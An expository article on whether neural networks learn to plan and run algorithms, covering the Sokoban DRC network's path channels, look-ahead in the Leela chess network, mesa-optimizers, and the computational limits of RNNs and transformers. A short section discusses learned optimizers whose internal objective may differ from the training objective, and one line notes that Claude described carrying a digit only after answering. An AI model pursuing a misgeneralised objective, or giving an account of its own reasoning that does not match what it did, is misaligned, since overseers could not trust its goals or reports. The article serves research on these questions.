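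Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. Roughly, this means that solving levels of any size is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, so a short list of rules is unlikely to be enough to solve them.

### A network trained only by reward

Earlier systems for such puzzles usually had a search program written by engineers, or a network whose layout copied one. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues asked whether a network built only from standard parts could learn to plan without either.

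The network, called the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has three recurrent layers. Each layer's state includes 32 grids, called channels, with one number for every square of the level. To update a square, a layer combines the values in the 3 × 3 block around it using small grids of weights, called kernels, which are the same for every square. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Its state carries over from one move to the next.

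The network trained by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, lost 1 for taking a box off, and received a small penalty for every step. After training, it solved 99 per cent of new levels of the same kind, compared with 96 per cent for a large feedforward network. On levels with seven boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent.

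Guez and colleagues treated planning as a property of behaviour. They looked for three signs of it: the network handles new situations, learns from relatively little data, and plays better when given more time to compute. A good set of heuristics could produce the first two, so the third is the most informative.

### Thinking time and pacing

Researchers give the network more time to compute by showing it the opening position several times and ignoring the moves it outputs. A network that looked up its moves in a table would not benefit. Guez and colleagues found that the extra time let the DRC solve about 5 per cent more levels of medium difficulty but did not help a simpler recurrent network.

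Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the DRC and measured a gain of 4.7 per cent from six extra steps. The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when run without them, which suggests that it had committed to moves before its plan was long enough.

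The player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which costs reward and achieves nothing on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels and found that most began within the first five steps. They suspected that this pacing gave the network time to plan, and tested the idea in several ways:

- Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about three-quarters of the early cycles.
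- When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the player's next 30 moves were unchanged in at least 60 per cent of levels.
- When they trained networks with a "do nothing" action that cost less than moving, waiting replaced much of the pacing.

The researchers accept that a few cycles may be accidents. The experiments are good evidence that something useful builds up in the network's state while the board stays the same. They don't show what it is, because a heuristic that spreads information gradually across the board would also benefit from more time.

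### Probes for a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. The network has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

Bush and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off a square, if at all, from the network's activations at that square. It did far better than a similar probe given the board itself, so most of the computation had happened in the network rather than in the probe. Drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the path first followed a short route that could not work, then changed to a longer one. Bush and colleagues could also steer the player onto a different route by altering the activations.

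They thought the process resembled a search that starts from the boxes and the targets at the same time. They based this description on watching the predicted paths change, and it did not explain how the weights produced those paths.

### Channels that hold future moves

To explain how the network plans, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels in its three layers. They found that many channels store the plan in a form that researchers can read without a probe. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the player will push a box right from that square.

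| Group | Channels | What the values indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where a box will go from each square |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the player will go from each square |
| Combined path | 29 | Several directions together |
| Next action on the grid | 4 | The next move, at the player's square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, repeated across the board |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
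| No label | 21 | Unknown |

Taufeeque and colleagues call the box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels "path channels". There are 59 of them.

The network has separate channels, for most directions, for pushes within about ten steps and for pushes further ahead. This lets it plan two pushes on the same square. If one box has to move right across a square and another has to move down across it later, a long-term channel stores the downward push until the first box has passed. The value then moves to a short-term channel.

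The network turns a plan into a move in stages. Agent-movement channels copy a box's path, shifted by one square to where the player must stand, and add a path from the player to the box. The next-action channels pick out the direction at the player's current square and pass it to the output.

### How a path grows

As a simplified example of the basic method, suppose a box is on square 1 of a straight corridor and its target is on square 6. The player has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the plan is complete when the box-right channel is active on all five.

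The weights that receive the image of the board first activate the channel at the box and beside the target. One kernel then copies activation one square to the right, and another copies it one square to the left.

| Updates | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two halves meet after two updates, whereas a path that grew only from the box would need four. The kernels also contain a rule of the game that nobody gave the network: pushing a box right moves it one square to the right.

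Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn. They are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it. Walls and targets add negative values that stop a path from growing through them.

Because the same few kernels work on every square, the method is more general than a collection of rules for particular positions.

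### A level with two equal routes

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down.

1. At the start, parts of both routes are active near the box and near the target. On the box's own square, the down and right channels have similar values.
2. The kernels for straight lines lengthen both routes, and the turning kernels carry them round their corners.
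3. The down and right channels suppress each other wherever both are active. The down channel also reinforces itself slightly more strongly, which breaks the tie.
4. By the end of the second time step, down has won on the box's square. The remaining updates strengthen that route, and the other disappears.

An invented example shows how this kind of competition works. Suppose each channel's new value is 1.5 times its own value minus half the other's, and values cannot go below 0 or above 1. If down starts at 0.52 and right at 0.48, the gap doubles with each update until the values reach these limits. The values become 0.54 and 0.46, then 0.58 and 0.42, and after five updates they are 1 and 0.

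To test whether this competition determines which route the network chooses, Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the down and right channels to zero, and both routes stayed active. Only the short-term channels compete in this way, so the network can keep a plan for later while following a different one now.

### Dead ends

The kernels that lengthen a path can also erase it. In one 20 × 20 level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a fork where it could go straight up or turn left. It went up, because the kernels for straight lines are stronger, then turned at one wall and ran into another. The second wall produced a strong negative value that spread back towards the fork and weakened the path, so the left route could grow instead and meet the path from the box.

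When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at the wall positive, the network did not backtrack, and its plan ran straight through the wall. They then tried the same kind of intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. It prevented the fading in 85 per cent of cases in long-term channels, but only 49 per cent in short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in short-term channels often come from competition between directions, so the explanation of backtracking is better supported for distant moves than for immediate ones.

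### Tests of the path channels

If the path channels store the plan, the network should play badly when their stored values are erased. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had carried over from the previous update, then let the network recalculate the channel from the current board and the other channels.

| Channels that lost their memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
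| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row rules out the possibility that the path channels matter more only because there are more of them.

The second test was whether changing activations could make the player take a different move from the one it was about to take. The scores are the share of cases in which this worked for at least one alternative move.

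| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels on the grid | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels only | 53.2% |
| Box directions found by an earlier probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions found by an earlier probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least interesting because their channels lead almost directly to the output. The 86.3 per cent score for box movement is better evidence, since the box-movement channels represent what will happen to the boxes and influence the player's moves less directly. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the low score for agent movement to cases in which the player was pushing a box, when the agent-movement channels have little effect.

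Four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, all had short-term and long-term path channels and similar kernels for extending paths. Most of them also clearly showed the pattern of competing directions. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, this comparison covers only structure, since the memory and intervention results come from the original network. The channels in the other four were also labeled by an automatic method whose labels only partly matched those assigned by hand.

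### Larger levels

The mechanism also explains why the network fails on some large levels. Its kernels are just strong enough for the small boards used in training, so on a 40 × 40 board a path fades after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the state by a constant. Paths then grew further, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level that it had previously failed. (They had to replace its final layers with a small probe, because those layers accept only a 10 × 10 board.)

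The paper gives the constant as 1.4 in its main text, but the appendix reports that 1.2 solved the level and that the plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4. The safest conclusion is that a modest increase helps and a slightly larger one can do harm. The experiment still supports the explanation, because it used an account of the weights to repair a specific failure. It also shows that the learned method is not fully general, since an ideal search would not need new weights for a longer corridor.

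### What remains unexplained

The most obvious gap is that 21 channels have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues think these channels are not very useful, and the 10.5 per cent fall for all non-path channels limits how much their memory can matter. But the unlabelled channels may account for some of that fall, because the test did not separate them from the other non-path channels.

The mechanism also doesn't explain when the network switches between boxes. The network may push one box part of the way, work on another and return to the first, which saves steps. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The DRC's grid-shaped state suits a game played on a grid, and a different kind of network might learn a different method.

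### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a network with a search program that tries out moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Given a single position, it assigns a probability to every legal move in one forward pass. Unlike the Sokoban network, it was trained on the results of a search program, though it still had to learn its own method of predicting them.

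The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because simple heuristics were less likely to solve them. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should use information about h4 while choosing the move to g6.

Three results suggest that it does:

- Jenner and colleagues copied the activations of one square from a run on a slightly altered position. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the third move ends, such as h4, the effect was typically enough to cut the correct move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Most other squares mattered much less.
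- One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the single number that controls this link to zero cut the correct move's probability by at least as much as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent in more than a tenth of the puzzles. This was usually more damaging than removing all 4,095 other links in the same head.
- A probe predicted the square of the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

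The first two are causal tests. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they chose unusually difficult positions, could not describe the full procedure, and followed only the best line of play. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position.

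### When the answer ignores the look-ahead

Leela can also find the right move and then play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applies Leela's output layers to its intermediate activations to show what move it would choose if it stopped early. The paper collects 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct solution is the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these lead to checkmate.

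Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on these positions to see whether look-ahead had failed and the earlier layers had been right by luck. They found that look-ahead was still running. The square of the third move was again unusually important, and the same link in layer 12 still carried information. In one puzzle, cutting that link lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The probe was 79 per cent accurate, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles.

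They think a learned preference for safe moves overrides it. In 87 per cent of forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, which Leela usually replaces with a quiet move. When they changed the activations in layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

That result supports their explanation but does not isolate the cause. On a general set of puzzles, the same change also let Leela solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved. The change may simply make Leela play more aggressively, which helps with puzzles because many of their solutions are sacrifices.

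The training objective does not seem to cause the mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search program that produces Leela's training targets, it put 93 per cent of its weight on the correct move. So a wrong answer is weak evidence that a network lacks an algorithm, and even if researchers find the algorithm in a network, the network may not follow its result.

### The definition of a learned optimizer

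In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches for weights that reduce an error or increase a reward. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer.

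The definition concerns internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the optimising, and the cap itself does not search for ways to do so.

Hubinger and colleagues care about the distinction because a network's own objective may differ from the one used in training. Suppose a network learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it encountered a blue door.

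### Whether the Sokoban network qualifies

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer, and that it shows mesa-optimizers exist among agents (systems that act in an environment). They exclude the transformers that perform regression in context, which other researchers had called mesa-optimizers, because those transformers are not agents.

The evidence that the DRC searches is fairly good. The network builds several partial paths, abandons those that reach dead ends and keeps one of the competing paths. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, had tentatively concluded that it does not search by comparing plans. They had found no activation that recorded how good each plan was, and the thinking time that a level required did not match the amount of work it took A*, a standard search algorithm. The later discovery of competing paths weakens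 that conclusion. But the paths compete while they are still growing, so the network does not finish several plans, score them and pick the best.

The objective is harder to find. In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues point to the values in the path channels. Targets produce positive values and obstacles produce negative ones, and the network selects the path with the higher values. They compare these values to a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to.

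One of their experiments counts against a close match. They started the network with two partial routes already in its state, one that would be 13 squares long when complete and one that would be 7. When each was two squares short of completion, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route was three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. The path values did not reflect length, even though training had penalised every step. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect first.

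The network's preference for short paths therefore results from how its paths grow, and no one has found an explicit representation of that preference. Taufeeque and colleagues could reply that the objective is only to get boxes onto targets. The network represents where the targets are, and its path values determine which route it keeps. This is a reasonable defence if "explicitly represented" can mean a score spread across many squares. On a stricter reading, an objective has to rank the plans for reaching a target, which the target's location alone does not do.

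The DRC also outputs an estimate of future reward, which looks more like an explicit score. Training uses this estimate to adjust the weights, but nobody has shown that the network uses it to choose between paths. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the estimate is mostly a count of the active squares in the path channels.

The evidence best supports the view that the DRC has learned a search procedure, but it has not shown that the network contains an explicit objective. A convincing test for an objective would change the search criterion while leaving the rest of the search alone. For example, researchers might find an activation that makes the network prefer short routes, reverse it, and check whether the same kernels now produce long ones.

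The case for Leela is weaker at present. Its network has an explicit objective, in the form of a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. But Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, this output gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move Leela chose. They got those estimates by running the network on each resulting position, which Leela does not do when it picks a move in a single forward pass. Leela's search program does make such comparisons, but engineers wrote it.

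## Networks that run programs, and the limits of fixed depth

The Sokoban network has learned one method for one game, and its plans fade on boards much larger than those it trained on. A neural network can run many different programs, as a computer's processor does, if the program is part of its input. Mathematicians have proved many results about how much one set of weights can compute this way, and researchers have built working examples by hand. Much less is known about when training finds such weights.

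### A network that imitates other networks

In 2012, Francesco Donnarumma, Roberto Prevete and Giuseppe Trautteur described a network with fixed weights that takes another network's weights as input and behaves like that network. Small subnetworks do the multiplications that connections normally do.

The odd-ones network contains two units, u = step(s + x − 0.5) and v = step(s + x − 1.5). An interpreter could replace both with a single design:

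output = step(a × s + b × x + c)

Here a, b and c are inputs, like s and x. With a = 1, b = 1 and c = −0.5, this unit works as u. Changing c to −1.5 turns it into v without changing any weights. But this unit must multiply inputs, and ordinary units only add them. One solution uses the identity a × s = ((a + s)² − (a − s)²) / 4, since a few units can approximate a square over a limited range.

An interpreter of this kind can hold only a fixed number of weights, so it can't imitate a network that needs more. To run every possible program, it would need memory that can grow.

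### Turing machines and unlimited precision

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a small control unit and an unlimited tape. At each step the control unit reads one square of the tape, writes a symbol, moves one square left or right, and may change its state. Such machines can carry out any procedure that a digital computer can. A universal Turing machine reads the description of another machine from its tape and imitates it.

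Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that a recurrent network with a finite number of units can simulate any Turing machine. Simulating a universal Turing machine takes at most 1,058 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and clips it, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.

The network has to keep the whole tape in its activations. Siegelmann and Sontag split the tape at the machine's current square into two stacks, piles of symbols with only the top one accessible. Moving along the tape means taking a symbol off one stack and putting it on the other. The network stores each stack as a single number q between 0 and 1, with q = 0 for an empty stack.

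| Operation | New value of q |
|---|---|
| Put a 0 on top | q/4 + 1/4 |
| Put a 1 on top | q/4 + 3/4 |
| Remove a 0 from the top | 4q − 1 |
| Remove a 1 from the top | 4q − 3 |

Pushing 1, then 0, then 1 onto an empty stack gives 0.75, 0.4375 and 0.859375. To read the top symbol, a unit clips 4q − 2, where q is the stack's value. For 0.859375, this gives 1.4375, which clips to 1. Removing that symbol gives 4 × 0.859375 − 3 = 0.4375, the previous value. A stack with 0 on top always lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one with 1 on top is always at least 3/4, so a single unit can read the top symbol however many symbols lie underneath.

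The simulation is also fast, taking about four network steps per machine step, but the precision it needs grows with the stack. Every symbol on the stack adds two binary digits to q, so a million symbols need an activation with two million binary digits. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, estimate that 32-bit numbers can hold about 15 symbols. Removing a symbol also multiplies any error in q by four, so an error of one in a million would corrupt the stack after about ten removals.

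The theorem therefore assumes exact arithmetic with numbers of any length, and as much time as the program needs after the input ends. It also depends on the kind of unit. A fixed-size network of step units, like those in the odd-ones network, has only finitely many states and can do no more than a finite automaton. Siegelmann and Sontag note that weights with infinitely many digits would let a network compute functions that no Turing machine can, but no physical network has such weights. They also chose the weights in their proof themselves, so the proof gives no reason to expect that training would find them.

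### Counting with ordinary precision

Weiss and colleagues asked what recurrent networks can do under realistic conditions, with finite precision and one step per input symbol. One of their tasks was to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb.

A counter is enough to recognize strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. It goes up by 1 at every a and down by 1 at every b, and the string is correct if the counter ends at 0 and no a comes after a b. On aaabbb it runs through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A finite automaton can't do the task for strings of every length, because it would need a separate state for every possible count. Counting also needs far less numerical precision than a stack. A 32-bit number with room for about 15 stacked symbols can count by ones to more than 16 million.

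The LSTM, a type of recurrent network that also appeared among the pole balancers, can count easily because of how it updates its stored values:

new value = f × old value + i × candidate

With f and i both at 1, the network adds a candidate of 1 at every a and −1 at every b. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), the type used in RAPTOR, instead takes a weighted average of the old value and a candidate between −1 and 1. Its values always stay between −1 and 1, so all its counts must fit within that small range.

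Weiss and colleagues trained small networks of both types on strings with up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM remained correct up to 256 of each, and one value in its activations clearly rose as it read the a's and fell as it read the b's. The GRU made mistakes even within the training range, accepting strings with one b too many once there were more than 38 a's. Both had reached perfect accuracy on held-out examples. Most of the incorrect strings in those examples probably had very unequal numbers of a's and b's, so an imprecise count would have been enough to reject them.

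Beyond 256, the LSTM rejected correct strings and accepted those with one extra b. Weiss and colleagues explain that f and i never quite reach 1, so the network might add 0.99 for every a but subtract only 0.98 for every b. After 100 of each, the counter would be at 1 instead of 0, and one more b would bring it almost exactly to 0. We would expect these mistakes from a network that has learned to count slightly inaccurately, while a set of unrelated heuristics would have no particular reason to fail in this way.

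### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

A transformer has the same number of layers whether its input has ten tokens or ten thousand, so a 30-layer transformer can't flip a bit a thousand times in succession in a single pass.

A network of fixed depth can still solve the odd-ones task, because a different algorithm needs very few successive steps. Suppose gate 1 outputs 1 if the string has at least one 1, gate 2 if it has at least two, and so on. On 1011 the four gates output 1, 1, 1 and 0. Alternately adding and subtracting these outputs gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1. The result is 1 for every string with an odd number of ones and 0 for every string with an even number. A longer string needs more gates, but the number of layers stays the same.

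Problems that have solutions of this kind belong to a class called TC⁰. More exactly, for every input length there must be a circuit of logic gates, including gates that compare the number of ones among their inputs with a threshold. The number of layers must be the same for all lengths, and the number of gates may grow only as a fixed power of the length. In plain terms, these are problems that a computer can solve in a constant number of rounds if it has enough parts working in parallel. (A "circuit" here is an arrangement of gates, not a part of a trained network.)

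*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, feedforward blocks that need little memory to compute, and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, that precision would be a small multiple of 20 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical system uses.

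*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), explains that the proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. The circuits need gates that can count because attention averages over many positions. Joining a fixed number of these circuits gives a larger one whose depth is also fixed.

Keeping track of five cups while someone swaps them is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. The cups have 120 arrangements, so a finite automaton with 120 states can follow any number of swaps. The networks described in the section on addition, which learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects, had a much easier task, because a table of 14,400 entries covers every pair. A long sequence of rearrangements appears to need a number of successive steps that grows with its length.

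These negative results depend on unproven assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the input length, though nearly all specialists believe it is. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs. For example, a transformer could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take only ten rounds, so a deep enough transformer could in principle handle them in one pass.

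The theorem also does not explain well why language models use heuristics for arithmetic. Adding, multiplying and dividing whole numbers of any length are all in TC⁰, so if a model has no general method for adding long numbers, the number of layers is probably not the reason.

### Writing down intermediate steps

A transformer can get around the limit by writing intermediate results before it answers, a technique known as chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. To process 1011, it could write the running answer after each bit (1, 1, 0, 1), computing each new answer from the previous answer and the next bit. The written tokens carry the running answer from one step to the next, as a recurrent network's state does.

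Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much this helps. The table combines their results with others that Kolaitis and Sengupta collected, where n is the input length.

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
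| Proportional to n | Everything a finite automaton can, and some other problems |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can |

The first two rows are limits on every transformer with logarithmic precision. The others show only that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs make extra assumptions about the design. They assume that every attention head divides its attention equally among only the best-matching positions, and that no position attends to itself. They also assume that each layer can select part of its input before rescaling it, which is slightly more general than the usual design. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues establishes the last row for softmax attention, the kind that real language models use.

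To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer writes one token for each step, recording the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. It can't change earlier tokens, so it has to reconstruct the tape from this record. Suppose the machine starts on square 0 and makes three moves:

| Step | Square | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Right |
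| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |

The transformer adds up the moves to get the machine's current position, square 1. It then looks up the last time the machine was on that square, step 2, where the symbol is 0. Attention can do both operations.

Siegelmann and Sontag's network needed unlimited precision because it packed the tape into a few activations. A transformer that spreads the tape over the tokens it writes needs only enough precision to tell their positions apart. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that even constant precision is enough to simulate any circuit with T gates, provided that the transformer writes T tokens and its activation lists grow slightly with the input.

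The network now needs many tokens instead of high precision. At one token per step, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 100 million tokens for an input of 10,000 symbols. The tokens also have to record the actual computation. Claude described carrying the 1 only after it had answered 36 + 59, so the description could not have helped it add.

### Programs compiled into weights

The weights described in these proofs would be tedious to write out by hand. In 2021, Weiss and her colleagues introduced RASP, a programming language whose basic operations correspond to what attention and feedforward layers can do. A RASP program for the odd-ones task could use an attention head to average the bits, which gives 0.75 for 1011. Feedforward layers would then multiply this by the length to get 3 and check whether 3 is odd.

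Tracr, released by David Lindner and colleagues in 2023, is a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a transformer. Researchers mainly use it to test interpretability methods. Since they know which algorithm a compiled transformer runs, they can check whether a method finds it. But the program is built into the weights, so each new program needs a new transformer.

A construction in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) has the same limitation but handles more general programs. It gives every line of the program its own group of attention heads. All the groups fetch their data at every step, and a feedforward layer keeps only the data for the line due to run. A longer program therefore needs a wider transformer.

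### Looped transformers

A looped transformer feeds its output back in as input, so it can run the same layers as many times as necessary. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes this as a way to add successive steps without putting each intermediate result into words. It reports a proof that looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that written steps can, in the same number of rounds.

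In 2023, Angeliki Giannou and colleagues designed a looped transformer that runs programs written with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different part of the program if the result is zero or less. With enough memory, this instruction is sufficient for any program. In *Loom*, Turkcan (2026) extended the design to 22 instructions and reduced it from ten layers to eight.

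Loom's state is a grid of numbers with 155 rows and 1,024 columns. Some columns hold data and others hold the program, with nearly every value equal to 1 or −1. Each pass through the eight layers runs one instruction:

1. Attention compares the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, with the address of every column, and copies the instruction that matches.
2. Three attention heads fetch the numbers that the instruction uses.
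3. A feedforward layer subtracts one number from another. The earlier layers prepare the numbers so that this subtraction gives the right result for any of the 22 instructions.
4. Attention writes the result to memory.
5. Two feedforward layers choose between the next instruction in the list and a jump.
6. The last layer resets stored values close to 1 or −1 to exactly 1 or −1.

The sixth step brings a value that has drifted to 0.99 back to 1 before the next instruction, so small errors don't add up and cause failure the way they did in the trained LSTM counter.

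Turkcan wrote a compiler that translates programs in a subset of C into Loom's instructions. His examples include a playable game of Snake with 210 instructions and a Sudoku solver with 284. The same 4.7 million weights run both programs on the standard grid, since the program is part of the state. Loom is therefore a clear example of a neural network that runs programs it receives as input. It is a small computer that uses 8-bit numbers and, in its standard form, holds up to 928 instructions. A larger memory needs a larger grid and new weights, so no single version of Loom can run every program.

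### A transformer that writes out its own execution

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a system from Percepta that uses written steps instead of a loop. Its seven-layer transformer contains an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction language that C compiles to. The transformer reads the program as tokens and writes a record of every step. To add 3 and 5, it records storing 3, storing 5, and then replacing them with 8.

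Each step has to find the latest value in some memory slot. If the transformer is looking for slot i, it gives a value in slot j the score

2 × i × j − j²

When looking up slot 3, slots 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8, and all the others score lower. Each stored value's score depends on only two numbers from that value, j and j², so the value can be treated as a point on a plane. A geometric search can find the highest score without checking every point, which keeps each step fast even when the record is very long.

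Neighbouring slots have similar scores, so ordinary softmax attention would put only about 56 per cent of its weight on slot 3 and mix in values from the others. Percepta's system instead always selects the slot with the highest score.

Tzamos reports that the system runs at more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. These are the company's own figures. The post's title is a little misleading, because this small transformer runs programs but has not learned language. The post presents a model that does both as a future possibility.

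### Processors inside language models

Some projects have since put compiled circuits into actual language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists several based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, including two processors and a file system. The paper's own project compiles a second trained network into the host model, though an ordinary program outside the model still directs the process.

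Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, compiled arithmetic circuits into two language models, one with 3 billion weights and the other with 4 billion. He kept the existing activations and added new ones for the circuits. This almost doubled the number of activations at each position in the Qwen model, although fewer than 0.06 per cent of the weights in the added circuits are in use.

One obstacle is that most language models rescale all their activations before each layer, by a factor that changes from token to token. A stored 7 might later become 1.4. Sah solves this by storing a 1 next to the 7. If the model shrinks both to a fifth of their size, the 1 becomes 0.2, and dividing 1.4 by 0.2 gives 7 again.

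The modified models solved 99.17 and 100 per cent of 1,200 problems with six-digit numbers, without any training on arithmetic. The circuits handle only whole numbers up to a fixed length, but they show that a language model of ordinary design has the capacity for exact arithmetic on numbers much longer than 36 and 59.

### What training finds

A person or a compiler built everything from the interpreter network to Sah's circuits. To find out what networks learn through gradient descent, researchers usually train them on short inputs and test them on longer ones.

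Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind did this on a large scale in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), training 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 500. These are some of the average accuracies on the longer inputs, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Task | LSTM | Transformer | LSTM-free recurrent network with a stack | Recurrent network with a tape |
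|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number of ones | 100% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a string | 61% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeat a string | 58% | 53% | 53% | 100% |

The stack and the tape are external memories that engineers attached to the networks, and the networks had to learn to use them. A stack suits reversal because the last symbol in is the first out. Repeating a string requires the symbols in their original order, which is awkward with one stack but easy with a tape. The networks therefore tended to succeed when their memory suited the task.

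The depth limit can't explain the transformer's failure on the odd-ones task, since that task is in TC⁰. Part of the problem is that longer inputs contain position numbers that didn't appear in training. Several of the same researchers reported in 2023 that training with randomly spaced position numbers, which adds no computing power, raised accuracy on longer inputs by 12 percentage points on average.

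The CLRS benchmark, which Petar Veličković and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests neural networks on 30 algorithms from a standard textbook, such as those for sorting a list or finding the shortest route on a road map. It gives the networks much more help, because they receive each algorithm's intermediate results as well as its answers during training, and they can repeat their computation as many times as the algorithm requires. The networks train on problems with up to 16 items and are tested on problems with 64.

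Later in 2022, Borja Ibarz and colleagues published a network design that did better on the benchmark. On the larger problems, its accuracy was above 99 per cent for breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting point, but below 1 per cent for quickselect, which finds, for example, the tenth-smallest number in a list. So even with enough steps and a worked record of each one to train on, a network can learn something that resembles an algorithm on small inputs but fails on larger ones.

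Training can also succeed, as it did with van Rossem and Saxe's odd-ones networks. Turkcan cites a proof by Back de Luca and colleagues that two-layer networks can learn to perform binary addition, multiplication and a subtract-and-jump instruction without error. The proof relies on a theory of extremely wide networks, which are much easier to analyse during training than ordinary ones, so it doesn't show what happens in a language model.

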